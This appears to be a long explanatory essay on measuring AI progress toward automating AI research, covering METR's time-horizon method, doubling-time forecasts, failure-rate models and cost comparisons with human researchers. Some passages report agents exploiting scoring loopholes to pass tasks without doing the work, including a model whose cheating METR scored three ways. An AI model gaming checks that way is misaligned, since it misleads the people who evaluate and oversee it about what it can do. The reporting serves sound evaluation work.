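The contest's maintainer thought he could accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, although he described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. One human contributor tried about 30 ideas in three days, and the one that succeeded gave a gain of 3.1%. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun since it began, and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress by comparison.

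The exact horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress, as METR's own check shows:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Making human work ten times as expensive multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120 and changes which model comes first. METR thinks its $2,500 figure for human work is probably too low because it leaves out much of the background thinking, and a higher figure would give the agents longer horizons. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours on background thinking over a year in which he set 18 records, or 28 hours per record. The two contributors' estimates of direct work averaged 24 hours per record.

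Other features of the test could have held the agents back. The starting code already contained some improvements made by AI, so some of the easier gains had already been made. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful, although it doubts that a cheaper one would change the horizons dramatically. On the other hand, training on this contest could have helped the agents, and the developers haven't disclosed whether they did any. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* points out, METR didn't test the strongest models of the summer, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. It also tested agents only on their own, and a researcher working with an agent might do much better than either alone.

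A limit of a few thousand dollars and evidence that agents are cheap can both hold, because they concern different work. Redwood Research puts the cost of a leading model at roughly 3% of human labour for tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds about half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord had raised the possibility that costs were growing faster than the length of the tasks, but Redwood finds no increase as models improved. The speedrun, by contrast, has no end point, and each further gain is harder to find, so an agent that starts out much cheaper than a person can end up costing more for the next 1% gain.

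The measure stops working when agents lead at every budget, because then the curves never cross. METR writes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, AI research would count as automated under many definitions, including Cotra's parity.

### An agent ahead on a budget of days

A newer benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), suggests that agents have already overtaken experts on some larger budgets. It is meant to measure one part of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and interpreting their results. The model under test describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and last up to 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent, at least two to a task.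 Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks as the human standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that standard. On average, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and their runs cost about 30 times as much. The experts had 4 to 16 paid hours to study the field beforehand, so unfamiliarity with it explains less of the model's lead here than it might on RE-Bench. Fast feedback could still explain much of the lead, since Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks whose results are quick and easy to check.

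TasteVal's trend depends strongly on how one measures success. The best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computing needed to reach a given score. It has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration, when measured by the quality of the final result.

Diminishing returns can produce such a gap. Suppose the experts score 1.0 at the end of their budget, and each doubling of computing has been adding 0.1. A model that scores 0.1 higher than they do at every point reaches their final score with half the computing, although its final score is only 10% better. Forecasters who think waiting for experiments holds AI research back will care more about the three-month doubling, while those who think the obstacle is problems that present methods can't solve, however much computing they use, will care more about the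 slower trend.

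## Measuring the length of task an AI can finish

RE-Bench is poorly suited to tracking AI progress over many years because its tasks are all about the same size. They are far too hard for the models of 2020 and mostly too easy for the best models of 2026. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by placing ten-second chores and day-long projects on one scale, based on how long they take humans. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR had to combine several test sets because no single one had questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025.

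According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over their scores on the resulting chart, and Wall Street investors study it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down.

### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) pools 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest are 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and thirty hours. The other seven are the RE-Bench tasks, each counted as eight hours long.

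The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
2. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, a run succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.
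3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero as tasks get longer. It uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten hours to twenty.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve has this formula:

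chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The formula gives it a 77% chance on a 15-minute task, 23% on a four-hour task and 8% on a 16-hour task. σ equals 0.8 when its input is 1.39, so a task at the agent's 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6, or 2.3, halvings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes. This slope is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

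An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore fails many tasks much shorter than an hour and finishes some that are much longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon is much shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

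### The values and the doubling times

In January, METR (2026) moved to version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon (version 1.0) |
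|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | | |

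The values for GPT-4, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are METR's from January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the o1 figure. The two 80% horizons come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and are based on the older task set, on which GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on the year the fit starts. A fit from 2019 gives a doubling time of about 196 days in both version 1.0 and version 1.1, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The doubling time from 2023 fell from 165 days in version 1.0 to 131 in version 1.1, and the doubling time from 2024 fell from 109 to 89. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, one of 131 days by about 7, and one of 89 days by about 17.

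Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On version 1.1, the estimate for the March 2023 release of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The models hadn't changed, but lower early estimates and higher later ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the new set is better overall. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so a different reasonable choice could have changed the doubling time again.

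In March 2026, after publishing the January figures, METR also corrected a modelling error, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That month, METR (2026) examined the effect of noise in the human times. If some human times are too long and others too short, hard tasks get mixed in with easy ones and the fitted curve becomes too flat. A flatter curve falls below 80% success at a shorter task length but, for the strongest models, falls below 50% at a longer one. METR roughly estimates that removing this noise would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%. Together, these changes would shrink a fivefold gap between the two horizons to about threefold. But METR couldn't rule out a cut to the 50% horizons of anywhere from zero to 60%.

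### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Version 1.1 of its task suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has measured how long humans take on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Suppose, for example, that the twenty longest tasks in a set each take 16 hours and β is 0.6. A model that completes 11 of them has a horizon of about 20 hours, and one that completes 13 has a horizon of about 33 hours. Completing two more tasks raises the estimate by more than half, and the set contains no 33-hour tasks to check it against.

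This is roughly what happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5.3 hours to 66. The data are therefore almost as consistent with a model no better than Opus 4.5 as with one that can do more than a week's work. Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the jump in early 2026 was real. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the benchmark was nearly saturated.

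Claude Mythos Preview then reached the edge of the range METR can measure. METR treats its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable and excludes models above that length when it fits the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, follows the same rule. The rule keeps very noisy estimates from skewing the fit, but an acceleration among the newest models can't show up in the trend until METR has tasks hard enough to measure them.

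Cheating makes the problem worse. Suppose a model completes ten of the twenty 16-hour tasks without cheating, fails four, and passes six by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. If METR counts the six as failures, the horizon is 16 hours. If it drops them, the horizon is about 46 hours, and if it counts them as successes, about 79. METR got three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

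Longer tasks would help, but testing them on people takes many hours. The original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. At that success rate, getting three successful attempts on each of ten 40-hour tasks would take about 2,300 hours, nearly as many as the study used in total.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*,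 cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is about 110 days, which is between version 1.1's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. It also roughly fits the older values, since going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would be a doubling every four months. However, those two numbers come from different task sets, and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. A forecaster who already expected a doubling every four months therefore has little reason to change her dates.

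In the same report, models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A horizon of one work week therefore applies to only some of what AI researchers do.

### Whose hours count

METR's testers average about five years' experience but don't already know the code they work on. To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave people a small set of fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were in line with predictions based on the contractors' times, but lower than predictions based on the maintainers' times. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a ten-hour horizon would correspond to half an hour to two hours of work for someone who knows the code well.

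METR responds that a horizon always depends on the people it is measured against, and that it trusts the horizon's growth rate more than its level. If every human completion time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

The defence fails if the error is larger for some lengths of task than for others. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. Its human times are estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They think the estimates are especially low for the easiest problems, which makes weaker models look worse than they are and the trend look too steep.

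In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several other ways of handling the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. METR's usual method ignores failures, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are because the people who would have needed longest never finished. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the human times for long tasks would be too short and the true trend would be faster than METR's.

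Across METR's whole set of tasks, the time a task takes a person predicts AI success rather well. Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical re-analysis of METR's data, also finds that human time is a good overall guide to difficulty for AI, apart from a kink in the relationship for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls measuring difficulty by human time a flawed premise. He has a point about individual tasks, since something slow for a person can be easy for a machine.

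### Clean tasks

Every task in the original set is scored automatically, and none involves working with other people or agents. Few heavily penalize a single mistake or require the agent to conserve a scarce resource. METR itself lists these differences from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes them central to its argument that the chart provides almost no evidence about the automation of real jobs. It also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

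To find out how much the cleanness matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is a fairly good answer to the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest tasks. It is a weaker answer to Witkin, because even the messiest tasks in the set are scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't cover tasks without automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate in October on research tasks of only two to four hours from its own staff's work.

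### What a 50% success rate means

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. It may have a 50% chance on every task, or it may always complete half of the tasks and never complete the other half. In the first case, eight independent attempts at a task would produce at least one success 99.6% of the time, so a company that could recognise the successful attempt could rely on the agent for nearly all one-hour tasks. In the second case, eight attempts would complete no more tasks than one.

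METR's data lie between these extremes. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, and that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Much of the 50% success rate therefore reflects which task the agent gets.

This affects the 80% horizon most. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings of that horizon. It can be the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The second horizon is shorter because a random pick will sometimes be a hard task. The post argues that METR computes roughly the first, and that its 80% horizons are about ten times too long as estimates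 of the second.

Alexander Barry replied in the comments that METR's standard model should already give something close to the second. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so differences in their difficulty have already flattened it. He also thinks the post's own model doesn't separate variation in difficulty from errors in estimates of human time. Someone had told him that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a measurement, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. A one-hour task that METR has wrongly listed as three hours will look surprisingly easy for its length, even if it is an ordinary one-hour task.

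## Reasoning from short tasks to long ones

Research projects at AI companies take weeks or months, but METR has very few tasks longer than a day. Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when AI research will be automated therefore have to extrapolate from short tasks to lengths nobody has tested. How they should do that depends on why longer tasks are harder for AI, and researchers disagree about why.

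Forecasters had this problem before METR's chart existed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using the human brain as a guide to how large the AI would need to be. The estimate depended heavily on what she called the horizon length, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This is almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that is learning to run a company. In the report, the computing power needed for training grows in proportion to the horizon length, so learning from week-long trials would take about 600,000 times as much as learning from one-second trials.

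Cotra put 20% weight on short horizons of seconds to minutes, 30% on medium ones of hours to days and 15% on long ones of weeks to years. She put the remaining 35% on other kinds of estimate and on the possibility that all of them were too low. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives her median date as 2050.

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would answer short questions better than most experts could in a minute, and a one-month AGI would run a large project for a month better than they could. Ngo's concept is much broader than METR's horizon, which mostly concerns software. METR (2026) notes that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models' vision was poor. At that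 ratio, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use.

Epoch AI gives an example from OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People succeeded about 73% of the time, and the leading AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and suggested that even areas with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. Many of its horizon estimates, however, fall outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks.

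### Extending the straight line

The simplest forecast assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. In March 2026, the leading model on METR's tasks had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long:

log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75 doublings

The date at which AI can do month-long tasks 80% of the time then depends only on how long each doubling takes.

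| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 months | August 2027 |
| Four months | 23 months | February 2028 |
| Seven months | 40 months | July 2029 |

These rates mostly come from other data. The 89-day and seven-month rates are METR's trends for 50% horizons. Four months is close to the 4.3-month estimate (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which covers models up to GPT-5.2.

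The 80% horizon may not keep pace with the 50% horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon rose quickly while companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, then returned to its old, slower slope after o3. If that is right, the seven-month row is the most realistic. But the 80% horizon went from 20 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes eleven months later, doubling every three and a half months. METR changed its task set in between, so some of that rise may not be real.

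The fast rate may also end soon. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but can't keep doing so once it is a large part. It forecasts that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. This wouldn't necessarily delay month-long tasks by much. If the doubling time were 89 days until March 2027 and seven months afterwards, AI would still reach month-long tasks around March 2028, because four of the 5.75 doublings needed would already have happened.

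The starting point also affects the forecast. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double every 170 days, and calculated for Redwood Research that it would reach a month at 80% reliability in mid-2029. The same rate from March 2026 gives November 2028. The higher starting point alone accounts for about nine months of the change in date.

Extrapolating along a straight line also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The 80% horizons of leading models were in this easy range as recently as GPT-5, so part of their past growth may have been unusually easy. Nobody has enough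 long tasks to tell whether there is another easy stretch, or a hard one, between a day and a month.

### A constant chance of failure

The straight line gives dates, but it doesn't explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do another day's work afterwards. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life, as with radioactive decay, and for a task of length t

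chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and solve for the length:

t / h = log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success at a given task length roughly four years after they reached 50%.

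Ord's curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's, with one parameter per agent instead of two. It explains why 50% and 80% horizons had grown at the same rate, since halving the chance of failure per minute doubles both. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the third that a constant half-life predicts, given the noise. Later models had lower ratios. GPT-5's was 0.18, from horizons of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.13, from a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, which a METR researcher cites in the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A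 low ratio means that agents fail more often on short tasks than a half-life implies but succeed more often on very long ones.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had added a second number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the measured ratios.

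The choice of curve greatly affects estimates for long tasks. The last column below uses the same type of curve as METR, with the slope from the earlier example of an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 23% |
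| Sixteen times the 50% horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 8% |

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is one-twentieth as long as on METR's. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% success.

Low ratios don't prove that agents become more reliable as they work, because errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If METR's rough correction for these errors applied to both models, Opus 4.5's ratio would rise from 0.13 to 0.23 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.31, almost exactly what Ord first predicted.

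Differences between tasks have the same effect, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single half-life would predict from the 45% that it completes only 4% of four-hour tasks. When they saw 25%, they might conclude that the agent makes fewer mistakes as it goes on. But its failure rate on each task is constant, and the result is higher than predicted because the successes at four hours are almost all on tasks with the longer half-life.

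Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither kind of horizon curve can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Zhao gets around this problem by using METR's repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so the comparison still works when they are mixed. If the failure rate falls during a task, it is lower in the second half of a long task than in the first, so the agent is less likely to succeed twice at the short task than once at the long one.

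The records showed no sign that any model's failure rate fell during a task. For the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, succeeding twice at a task was typically as hard as succeeding once at a task about 1.4 times as long. If the failure rate were constant, the second task would be twice as long. The shorter length suggests that failure rates rise during a task, perhaps because errors build up. Alternatively, tasks may get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

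Zhao's evidence for a rising failure rate is fragile. It disappears for all ten models when the analysis includes only tasks whose human times METR actually measured. It also depends on repeated runs being independent, and a shared technical fault that made several runs fail together would look like a rising failure rate. Zhao says a proper test would need agents to attempt the same task at several lengths.

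### When an agent can repair its mistakes

Some forecasters think that each doubling of the horizon will eventually take less time than the one before, because agents will get better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. An agent with a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour of work has a 50% horizon of 6.6 hours if it never repairs one. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99% it is 693 hours. An agent that repaired every mistake would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete.

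Whether the horizon doubles faster over time depends on how the agent gets better at repairing its mistakes. If the share of mistakes it repairs rises from 80% to 90% in one year, the horizon doubles, and another ten percentage points the next year would make it infinite. But if the share left unrepaired halves each year, the horizon doubles every year and growth stays exponential. The argument for acceleration therefore depends on the last few kinds of mistake being no harder to fix than the earlier ones, and they could well be harder.

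*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* instead argues that the trend must accelerate because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The horizon must therefore become infinite at some date, which can't happen under steady exponential growth. The post notes that this depends on how one interprets horizons. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that the acceleration will begin before AI can do month-long tasks. The post also says that help from AI with research could speed up the doublings, while limits on chips, money and energy could slow them down. If the doublings get shorter, it will be hard to tell whether better repair or faster research is responsible.

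Kokotajlo's early view that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 was based on a related idea. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to make progress on a task over very many steps. In Kokotajlo's view, companies mainly had to train AIs to do that.

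Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in August 2025, accepted that growth in AI's time horizon would eventually accelerate but doubted that this would matter much before AI could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. He put the chance of acceleration doubling the average pace before then at 10–15%, and reported that Kokotajlo put it at about 35%. Greenblatt noted that the horizon had already doubled many times and that a plain exponential still fitted well. He also thought that people need different skills for a week's work and for several months' work, but much the same skills for a few months and a few years. If so, doublings would start to get easier at a few months rather than at a day or a week, and he expected this to happen at longer task lengths for AI than for people.

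A simple example shows how much this matters. It again starts from 3 hours 6 minutes in March 2026 with a four-month doubling time, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| 80% horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | February 2028 | September 2027 |
| 125 working years | August 2031 | December 2028 |
| No limit | never | July 2029 |

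Acceleration brings month-long tasks forward by only five months, but it brings the 125-year horizon forward by more than two and a half years.

METR's results give little help in choosing between the columns, because curves of both kinds fit them equally well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a definite date, and the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start. One of the flexible curves allowed growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the data did count against slower growth.

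By April 2026 Greenblatt thought acceleration had already begun for one kind of work, software projects that need no new ideas and have easily checked results. On such projects, an agent can run its tests, see what is broken and keep trying.

### Whether long tasks are chains of short ones

Greenblatt's evidence for that claim included two software projects in which agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with little human help. He estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years.

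One reader replied that these tasks might be long without needing much skill at long tasks. The reader suggested measuring instead how many hours each person would need to spend on the project if an unlimited supply of people could work on it and each left after that time. A newcomer rebuilding an existing program that comes with tests can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves and fix that one thing, so a few days per person might be enough. Searching software for security holes is similar, since different people can look in different places. On this measure, the horizon might be only a few days or a week, which is not far from an ordinary extrapolation of METR's trend.

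The reader also expected a crowd like this to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and to write code that is hard to maintain. The agents' work had roughly these faults. Greenblatt called their code low quality, although he later found ways to improve it.

Splitting a long task into short pieces only helps if someone can check the pieces. An agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour pieces has practically no chance of completing 167 of them in a row, which is about a month's work. With a reliable check after each attempt and up to three attempts per piece, the same agent gets each piece right 99.2% of the time and completes the month's work 26% of the time.

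Greenblatt broadly agreed with the reader and said his own software for running the agents mostly splits up tasks. But he thought a short horizon was more impressive under the new measure. An AI that could match a relay of people who each work for a week might speed up AI research a lot, and would matter much more than an AI with an ordinary one-week horizon. He added that AIs may become unusually good at relay work because they can read another worker's notes very quickly.

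Other work is hard to hand over in pieces. Greenblatt's examples are software in which many parts run at the same time and software that depends on clever algorithms, where a person may have to understand the whole system before changing any of it. He also gave his agents the AI research task of improving something that people had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, compared with months' worth on the software projects. They mostly adjusted details, and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

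This changed the reader's picture of the future. If AI can do long projects only by splitting them up, it will learn less on the job, and people will have to put more effort into preparing the work and stay closely involved until later in the process. The reader's forecast dates didn't change much. Even a cautious extrapolation suggested that AI would strictly outperform people on computer-based projects in two to four years.

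### What a strong short-task result is worth

A new model might succeed on 90% of one-hour tasks when forecasters had expected 80%. If its failure rate is constant throughout a task, its half-life (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is 6.6 hours instead of 3.1. Its horizons at every success rate are then about twice as long as expected. If horizons double every four months, the forecast date for month-long tasks moves about four months earlier.

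Improvement on short tasks is weaker evidence of progress on long ones if failures depend mostly on which tasks an agent gets. The extra successes might all come from one kind of task, such as fixing a fault that produces a clear error message, and month-long projects might include very little of that work. The model would then be no closer to completing those projects.

If the model is one doubling ahead, a forecaster who expects acceleration should also move her date by about four months. Evidence that the doublings were getting shorter would move her distant dates much further, but one result can't show that. In the example above, the second doubling is only 12 days shorter than the first, while METR says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which amounts to four months of progress.

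The result is most informative about projects that can be split into separate pieces. With three attempts at each piece and a reliable way to check them, an agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour pieces would complete the 167-hour project 85% of the time, up from 26%. That calculation doesn't apply if one person has to understand the whole project to do it, and success on one-hour tasks is then much weaker evidence of whether an agent could finish it.

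## Tasks that can be checked automatically and research that cannot

How long a task takes a person is only one guide to how hard it is for AI. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated for Redwood Research that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

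Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on METR's tasks in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Under Greenblatt's factors, its horizon would be 240 hours, or six working weeks, on easily checked software, but only four to six hours on ordinary company work. If horizons double every four months, going from the shorter horizon to the longer one takes almost two years. A forecaster who applied the horizon for easily checked software to company research could therefore expect automation almost two years too early.

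Greenblatt had expected the factor of 20 to be about 4, and this mistake is partly why he raised his probability of automation by the end of 2028. He thinks a better scaffold than METR's would help the models somewhat on its tasks, but that most of the gap is real. Many of the METR tasks that models still fail are harder to check, or harder to solve through a long series of small improvements.

### Write tests, improve, repeat

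Agents do so well on easily checked software because they can find their own mistakes. Greenblatt describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. The agent writes a set of tests for the program it has to build.
2. It works on the program, runs the tests and sees what fails.
3. It fixes the failures and runs the tests again.
4. From time to time it improves the tests themselves, or several AIs write separate sets, so that one bad test doesn't ruin the result.
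5. It carries on for as long as the budget lasts.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program, of which 40 help and 60 do harm, and each harmful change does as much harm as each helpful one does good. Without tests, the program ends up worse than it started. With tests that catch every harmful change, the agent undoes those 60 and keeps the 40 that helped, so it makes steady progress even though most of its changes are harmful.

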